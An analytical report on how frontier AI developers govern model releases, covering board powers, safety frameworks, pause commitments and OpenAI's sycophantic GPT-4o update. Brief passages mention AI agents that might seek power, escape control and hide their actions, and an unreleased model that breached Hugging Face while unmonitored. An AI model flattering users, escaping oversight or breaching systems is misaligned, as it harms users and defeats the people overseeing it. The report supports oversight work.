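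Other commentators describe the filing differently. According to the summary of Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), the filing shows who can pause a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions. These accounts may be compatible. An executive could have the authority to pause a release even if the board has no reserved right to decide, and the trustees could stop some decisions through the directors they choose. An assessor should ask Anthropic which clause applies to releases.

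Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, so a majority of Anthropic's directors could order a delay or replace the chief executive even without an explicit mandate. If a mandate required the directors' approval for a launch, the launch would wait until they had voted. Without that requirement, it goes ahead unless the directors hear about the danger, arrange a meeting and agree to object, all within the eight days of the earlier example.

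#### What a delay would cost the people in charge

Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 5 percent, each founder would lose a little over $1 billion on paper, about $210 million of it from the shares they intend to keep. Two of the founders are directors. The trustees would lose nothing, but Anthropic could pay the directors they choose partly in shares, so an assessor should find out whether it does.

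Amazon and Google each own more than 13 percent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They and other suppliers have influence through contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its bills. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The listing may have made it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay for now. The company had to pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year after September 30 and expected to net about $117 billion from selling shares, so it could lose some revenue and still make those payments. But it can meet its roughly $900 billion in commitments over a longer period only if its revenue keeps growing. Sharma advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

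Neither the Trust nor the directors it chose are publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted. The Trust's main job is to fill four board seats. It has appointed directors, including Narasimhan in April 2026, but it also left a seat empty for at least five months, which is a poor sign.

The balance will change as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer trying to take control. The Trust would become the most powerful group in the company, so the quality of the trustees matters more in the long run than it does today.

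### OpenAI: a foundation committee that can halt a release

OpenAI has the explicit power that Frazier could not find at Anthropic. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns only 26 percent of the business, but under an agreement with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove all of the commercial company's directors. The same agreement covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Stokel-Walker reports can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

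OpenAI's committee can stop a model even if it passes the company's own rules, which is the most valuable part of its power. Suppose OpenAI set a threshold too high, so that a model passed even though an attacker could use it to break into a hospital's network after a few attempts. A committee that could only enforce the company's rules would have to let the model through. OpenAI's committee can stop it and tell the company to rewrite the threshold.

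However, OpenAI does not need the committee's approval for each launch. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides on each release after hearing from an internal advisory group, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees. It can do that only if someone tells it about the problem, so an assessor should ask whether it saw the two employees' e-mails about poor monitoring.

The Foundation is also not fully independent, since many of its directors sit on the commercial company's board. A director might approve a budget that depends on a June launch, then have to decide at the next meeting whether to stop that launch. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit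 would mainly have given out grants.

The Foundation has money at stake too. If halting a launch reduced the value of OpenAI's business by $10 billion, the Foundation's stake would lose $2.6 billion in value, which it could otherwise have spent on charity. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they might honestly believe that the lost charitable work outweighed a small risk from the model.

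Two members of the committee have weaker ties to the business. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He can attend the commercial board's meetings but can't vote. An assessor should find out who can replace the committee's members. If a majority of the Foundation's board can, directors who sit on both boards could remove a chair who kept halting launches.

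In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave unusually frank reasons for accepting the job. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said these figures express his beliefs and were not produced by a model. He is concerned that AI may soon automate AI research, so that each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which then make further improvements. He is also concerned that developers, by training AI agents to get as much reward as they can, could teach them to seek power, escape human control and hide what they have done.

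He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

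That is good advice for assessing his own committee. Christiano's appointment makes it more likely that a member will understand a dangerous test result and argue for a delay. But he is only one member, and the committee is not publicly known to have ever halted a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not show whether the committee could overrule the executives.

### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

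Founders with special shares are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders' votes decide more at the other large AI developers than at Anthropic, because no trust or foundation there chooses a majority of the directors.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and board chair, held about 61 percent of the company's votes in 2025 with about 13 percent of its shares. If Meta's directors tried to stop him from releasing a model, he could replace them. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Before the two companies merged, he held about 79 percent of SpaceX's votes and 42 percent of its shares, according to filings with a US regulator.

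At Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, but neither is the chief executive. The directors could therefore overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as long as the founders supported them or did not intervene.

At Alphabet and Meta, the committees that oversee major risks also oversee the companies' accounts. In 2024 an investor proposed adding AI explicitly to the written duties of Alphabet's committee. The proposal failed. Page and Brin can defeat any shareholder proposal by voting against it. An audit committee can oversee AI safety well if it has the time and expertise, but its members also have to review the financial statements of one of the world's largest companies. The Joint Commitment covers all three companies, and independent directors should soon begin to meet about AI safety under it.

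| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Board body that oversees AI safety | Explicit power of that body to halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a check on one of its four seats | Safety and risk committee | None found |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Yes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Audit and compliance committee, as part of its work on major risks | None known |
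| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Audit and risk oversight committee, as part of its work on major risks | None known |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Unclear | None known |

Founder control can help safety. A founder who wants to delay a dangerous model can ignore investors who complain about lost sales, whereas an ordinary chief executive might lose their job. But the public then depends on one person's judgment, and on that person not changing their mind. The directors of a founder-controlled company still have some influence, since they can argue, insist that the minutes record their objections, or resign publicly. An assessor could credit directors who have done these things, but they should not pass the independence test, because the founder can remove them.

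### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and outsiders. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Public benefit status does more to free directors than to empower anyone else. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and investors would find it hard to sue them for it.

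It is much harder to make the directors choose safety when they don't want to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors struck, and Delaware law requires those suing to hold, between them, at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, but the $2 million limit means that a group with about 22,500 shares could sue at the November 20 price. OpenAI is still private, so its investors would need the full 2 percent.

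Winning the case would be difficult because the law protects directors who were properly informed and had no personal interest in the decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. If Anthropic's board read a worrying safety report, discussed it for an afternoon and decided that the model's medical benefits justified the risk, a court would probably not overturn that decision, even if most safety researchers disagreed. Most large investors would also have little reason to sue, since they would have to pay legal fees and winning would make their own company less profitable.

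Anthropic wrote that it created the Trust because public benefit status allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The trustees can replace directors who neglect the company's public purpose. But nobody outside the company can easily make the trustees act, and the agreement that governs the Trust was still not public in October.

State attorneys general can also hold OpenAI to its commitments, because they supervise charities and the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. If OpenAI prevented the Safety and Security Committee from halting a release, California's attorney general could accuse the company of breaking its agreement with the state. The attorney general is an elected official with other priorities and may not learn of a problem in time, but this is still a stronger check than relying on shareholders to sue for the public's benefit.

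Public benefit corporations in Delaware must tell their shareholders at least every two years how they have promoted their stated purpose. The companies largely choose how to measure this, and experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". An assessor reading these statements should therefore look for a decision that lost the company money, and give little weight to a list of good causes.

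### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had very strong formal authority. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors did not answer to investors, who could not vote them out.

The board's removal of Altman lasted four days. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company that could no longer build or run its models. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

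The board's reasons for dismissing Altman are disputed. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found the cause was a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not concern about AI safety. The directors said little in public at the time. The episode is therefore better evidence about the limits of a board's power than about how boards handle dangerous models.

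The most important of those limits was the staff's ability to leave. Much of an AI developer's value, unlike a factory's, is in what a few hundred people know, and competitors will hire those people within days. Directors who want to overrule a chief executive therefore need to persuade the staff as well as win the vote. OpenAI's board made this harder by not explaining its decision in detail. A board that could show employees a failed safety test would have a better chance of persuading them.

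Halting one release should also be easier than dismissing a popular leader. If a committee told OpenAI's staff to wait six weeks and fix a specific danger, few would have reason to resign, and the safety team might be relieved. This gives the Safety and Security Committee's power an advantage over the board's power in 2023. The advantage would shrink if the chief executive defied the committee, since the Foundation would then have to remove him and could face the same revolt.

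Anthropic has given its employees a formal role that OpenAI's staff did not have in 2023. Their vote on the designated director could protect an independent director from a Trust that no longer served its purpose, or block a director who would delay the company's next product. Many employees own shares, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. An assessor might ask whether employees would hear the trustees' reasons before voting, because OpenAI's staff had to choose a side without knowing the board's reasons.

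A serious objection to giving independent directors more power is that they may use it in ways that hurt the company. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and let it keep an independent board to look after its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories, and seven US states responded by withdrawing almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, called the arrangement "ill-considered" and told Fortune that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

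Fried's objection applies to Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors and bear none of the losses from a bad decision. Directors who can stop a dangerous launch can also stop a useful one for poor reasons. The best response is to limit what they can do without explaining themselves. For example, a committee could be allowed to halt a release for 30 days on its own authority but required to give the whole board written reasons for a longer delay. Unilever eventually sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company over the objections of the Ben & Jerry's board, even though nobody could remove those directors.

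### Does structure change what companies do?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, Lévesque (2026) argues that differently organized AI companies behave alike when safety is expensive. If so, boards and trusts do not make a large difference. Google is part of an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to serve humanity, but according to Lévesque "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of their financial interests.

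She attributes this to AI's need for capital. A company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars for its next models needs investors who expect a return, regardless of any commitments to humanity in its charter. Anthropic's contractual commitments of about $900 billion fit this explanation well. So does Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Google's decision in 2025 to drop its pledge not to use AI for weapons is another example.

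The best counter-evidence is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other military contractors.

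Losing the contract was a small sacrifice, since the full $200 million was about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, and Anthropic's executives told a court that it could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic also gained customers and goodwill by refusing, which might have helped make up for the losses. But its executives could not have been sure of that in advance, and they could have avoided the risk by agreeing. Their decision is hard to reconcile with a claim that companies resolve *any* tension in favor of money.

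Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Both companies were public benefit corporations that needed a great deal of capital, yet Anthropic lost the government's business and OpenAI gained it. Lévesque's claim that these companies all converge looks too strong in this case. Her doubts about legal structure hold up better, because two companies with the same legal form acted differently.

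Anthropic's trust might explain the difference, but there is no public evidence that the trustees or the directors they chose made the decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly defended the refusal, and the founders' views are a simpler explanation. Founders who care about safety may be more likely both to create a trust and to refuse such a contract, just as cautious banks may be more likely to set up risk committees. The dispute is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's leaders in 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop them or their successors from doing something dangerous.

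An assessor should give a company some credit for a board with the right powers, since directors can't use powers they don't have, but should give full marks only if the board has overruled management when doing so meant a real sacrifice. Most companies will have no such case, but they could rehearse one. The safety team would send the directors a realistic but invented test result eight days before a pretend launch, without telling them in advance when the exercise would happen. The company would record how long the result took to reach the directors, how soon a quorum could meet, and whether the engineers who control the launch would obey an order from the board that the chief executive opposed. If the directors didn't meet until after the launch date, the company would learn, without risking a real launch, that its board could not have stopped one in time.

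## Checking how release decisions are made

Even a board that can halt a launch will leave most launches to managers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in less than a year. A board that met once a quarter could not have discussed each one beforehand. An assessor therefore also has to find out how managers decide. A good way to start is to choose one recent launch and ask for the documents produced at each step of the decision.

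| Step | Question for the company | Evidence from a mature process |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Which dangers do we test for? | A dated list, with reasons for leaving out other dangers |
| Set thresholds | Which results would require more safeguards or a delay? | Thresholds with a date earlier than the first test |
| Run tests | Does the model cross a threshold? | Results for the version that launched, including any tests that staff repeated |
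| Judge safeguards | Do the protections work well enough? | Results of attempts to defeat them, next to a target from before the tests |
| Recommend | Should we launch, wait or limit access? | A signed recommendation, with any dissent |
| Decide | Who approves the launch? | A name, a time and reasons, especially for rejecting the recommendation |
| Record and report | Do the directors know? | Proof of what they received, and when |

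The date a company set a threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. If the company wrote the threshold the day after a test, it may have chosen one that the model would pass.

### Choosing the risks and testing for them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all of these steps. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe danger is one that could kill or badly hurt thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions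 of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that made many users' depression slightly worse would not qualify, so OpenAI has to catch that problem some other way.

Other companies' lists are different. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them for, and automated research, but not hacking by users. Anthropic does take hacking seriously, since its Mythos model was one of those that developers thought too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most companies also promise very little about looking for dangers that nobody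 has listed yet.

OpenAI sets a High threshold and a Critical threshold for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High for hacking if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The model in the imagined launch can break into a poorly defended company network, so it might not reach High. Someone would have to judge whether the test network was reasonably hardened, and eight days before launch, that person would be under pressure to decide it wasn't. A more mature threshold would describe the test network in advance.

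OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and can add slower studies, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. For example, a model that refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks can't score above 10 percent, even if it could complete 60 of them for an attacker who got around the refusals.

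It also matters who runs the tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. An assessor could establish who is responsible for testing by asking who tested the last three models and whom those people report to.

If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a report on its safeguards. They list the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, how well it works and the risk that remains. Such a report is hard to interpret without a target, because a filter that blocks 85 percent of attacks would meet a target of 80 percent but not one of 99 percent.

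### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, the reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for more evidence, or it can recommend a launch, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. This right is useful because it lets staff see when a launch contradicts the recommendation.

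Anthropic organizes its review around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, rather than around individual launches. Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic's experts draft a report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and releases. If Anthropic launches a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

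Giving a named officer a share in the decision is better than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the safety group only advises. But the policy sets no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not specify who can dismiss the officer. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it, roles that a cautious company might separate.

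Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the risk anyway. This exception is valuable because a company is most likely to use that argument when its own model is dangerous. But the exception applies only if someone decides that the argument plays a major role, and the officer interprets the policy.

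Anthropic has also agreed to outside review of some Risk Reports. It must arrange a review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. The Trust can request reviews in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments could arrive five weeks after the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report. Until it does, outside review may come too late to prevent a bad decision, though it can still embarrass the company for making one.

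Outsiders can learn which test results should worry Google DeepMind, because the company has detailed thresholds for misuse, for AI research and for models that act against their developers' wishes, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

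Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk. The version of xAI's policy that METR examined in December 2025 had conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. If they are right, xAI could release a model that had crossed a threshold without breaking its own rules.

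### When leaders can override the safety recommendation

Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or decide without hearing it, and the group cannot "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leaders may rarely need to overrule the group, because a member who repeatedly recommends delays might not be reappointed, and that could discourage other members from recommending them.

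The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the chief executive's power to override the safety group. There is a reasonable case for keeping it, because a safety group can be wrong, needless delays also hurt people, and a company needs someone who is clearly responsible for the decision. But a private override lets the chief executive avoid a check when the public needs it most.

A company could keep the override and make it harder to abuse. For example, it could require the chief executive to write down his reasons for rejecting a recommendation to delay, then wait five days while a board committee reads them. OpenAI's framework lets the board's safety committee review decisions and lets the board reverse them, but doesn't require such a wait.

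An assessor could learn a lot about how a company uses its override from three numbers: how many launches the safety group reviewed, how often it recommended delay or stronger safeguards, and how often leaders refused. Suppose the safety groups at two companies each reviewed 40 launches. The first group recommended delay or stronger safeguards eight times, and leaders refused once. The second group made no such recommendations, so leaders had none to refuse, but this may be because the group had stopped objecting.

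### When competitors do less

A company can also weaken its framework in response to what other companies do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

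The reasoning is sound for a single case. If anyone can get help with hacking from a competitor's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model will stop few attackers and frustrate honest security researchers. But the risk can add up when many developers reason this way. Suppose that each time a developer relaxes its limits, the overall risk rises by 2 percent, which that developer considers too small to matter. After ten such changes, the risk is about 22 percent higher (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), even though every developer has followed its own rules. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

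The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its competitor also demands little when the competitor is careless. If the competitor blocked 50 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from 95 percent to 55 percent and still meet the condition. The requirement to announce the change is a better protection, because other people can object. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' models in its ordinary judgments about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a special announcement of those judgments. An assessor should look for comparisons with competitors' models in the group's written reasons.

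Meta builds a similar comparison into its thresholds, which depend on how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. A model that crosses a threshold might therefore no longer cross it once a competitor's model can enable the same attack, even though Meta's model has become no safer.

### How companies changed their promises to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not provide the safeguards a model required, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do. The new promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

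| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
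| At least one such competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors does not bind it if even one of them lacks strong measures. If it had four close competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of having strong measures, all four would have them only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). For the promise to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all four had them. Neither promise would cover a model that could break into networks but not automate AI research.

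Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

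Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, but wanted one only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

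Anthropic is right that a pause by one company could leave the public no safer. It is also more honest to withdraw a promise than to keep one that the company expects to break. But the critics have the better argument about timing. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless competitors continued. The old promise was valuable because it would bind the company when keeping it became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. Employees, customers and officials who relied on it now have reason to trust the new promises less.

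OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out such abilities in a coming model, Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated September 3, four weeks after that conclusion. OpenAI released Astra as its first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview*. It had planned to offer the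 most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers at first.

The two-week pause was a real sacrifice for a company with strong competitors, though a much smaller one than the open-ended pause Anthropic used to promise. OpenAI also sets the Critical standard itself. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document on August 18, after Astra's tests. An assessor should therefore ask when OpenAI finished the Critical standard and who approved it. If staff wrote the standard to match the protections Astra already had, the rule requiring a halt did little more than delay the launch.

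### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The best public record of an ordinary release decision going wrong is OpenAI's own account of an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The model became sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

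| Check | Result | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good | Favored it |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Favored it, and persuaded OpenAI to go ahead |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly "off", and some worried about its tone and style | Raised a doubt, which OpenAI overruled |
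| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Nothing that stopped the launch | Could have blocked it |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Used mainly to follow progress | Did not normally block launches |
| Test for sycophancy | Did not exist in the release process | None |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test that a model had to pass. The experts who sensed a problem had no measurements to weigh against the good results from the user trial. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' doubts but launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

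The user trial was also less independent of the model's training than it looked. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI also looks at this kind of rating in its user trials, among other measures. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally score well on those ratings. Ten times as many users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem. The experts' impressions deserved more weight than the small number of experts suggested, because they came from a different kind of evidence.

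By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The quick repair supports the case for learning from releases, but it depended on OpenAI running the model on its own computers, since a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Later that year, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, about 750,000 users would have shown such signs each week at the time of the update, though nobody has shown how many people the update harmed.

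OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements and even if a user trial goes well. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. These are good corrections, but the account comes from OpenAI itself, which published it a week after the problem appeared and didn't name the person who approved the launch. An assessor could ask how many launches OpenAI has since delayed because of testers' impressions. If it has delayed none out of dozens, the testers may still have no real influence.

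### What review fits into 12 days

Google released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, or about one every 12 days, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If a company reviewed models one at a time at that pace, it might spend three days on automated tests, four on attempts by experts to misuse the model, three on testing the safeguards, and one each on the recommendation and the decision. That would leave no time to repeat a test with a confusing result. If the safety team found a problem that took six weeks to fix, three more models would be due before the first was ready.

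Companies can prepare several models at once, so frequent launches don't prove that reviews are rushed. Closely related models can also share safeguards, and OpenAI expects most of its releases to need few new safeguards. But the reviewers have to keep up. If every model had a 30-day outside review, two or three reviews would be in progress at any time, probably done by the same few experts.

In 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. If three months was too short for a careful assessment then, a company that releases a model every 12 days can't fully review each one and has to choose which releases get a full review.

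Companies usually give small updates a lighter review, which can miss a large increase in capability that builds up gradually. For example, if a model succeeds in 30 percent of hacking tests at its full review and each of five updates adds 4 percentage points, no update looks alarming compared with the one before it, but the fifth succeeds in half the tests. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review. OpenAI's framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but the company has to test an update to know whether it qualifies.

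### Use inside the company before launch

A model can do harm before the launch that these reviews prepare for. Constantin reported that the model that breached Hugging Face had not been released, and that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on it because the company had underestimated what it could do. Developers also give new models to their own engineers, often with access to internal code and computers. Giving engineers a model is also a release decision, but it may happen without a launch date, an announcement or formal approval.

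OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. During that period, the company relied on its own assessment of a model that hundreds or thousands of employees might have been using. OpenAI may have done enough of its own testing beforehand, and staff can discover faults that testers miss. The institute recommends that the company evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins.

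Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime. Anthropic also reviews its decisions about internal use in later Risk Reports, which helps it learn from mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

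OpenAI tightened its controls after the breach. Since August 7, 2026, it has monitored all of Astra's tool use, and it now requires the same monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes. It is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, although a fast-moving model could do a lot of damage in that time. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required, or roughly $20 million on a run that would otherwise cost $100 million, and that expense is good evidence of commitment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

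A company with high impact should approve each of these stages separately, with a named person responsible for each. An assessor can check whether it does by putting five dates in order: when the model first got access to tools, when staff outside the research team began using it, when the safety group received the test results, when outside testers finished, and when the public got access. If staff began using the model in March and the safety group received the results in May, someone made an important release decision in March, perhaps without realizing it.

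## Checking audits and channels for staff warnings

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives, who choose what to show them and may not have noticed every problem. To learn about problems that executives leave out or miss, a board needs auditors who can investigate without the executives' permission and a way for staff to report problems without going through their managers.

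### Four checks that people call audits

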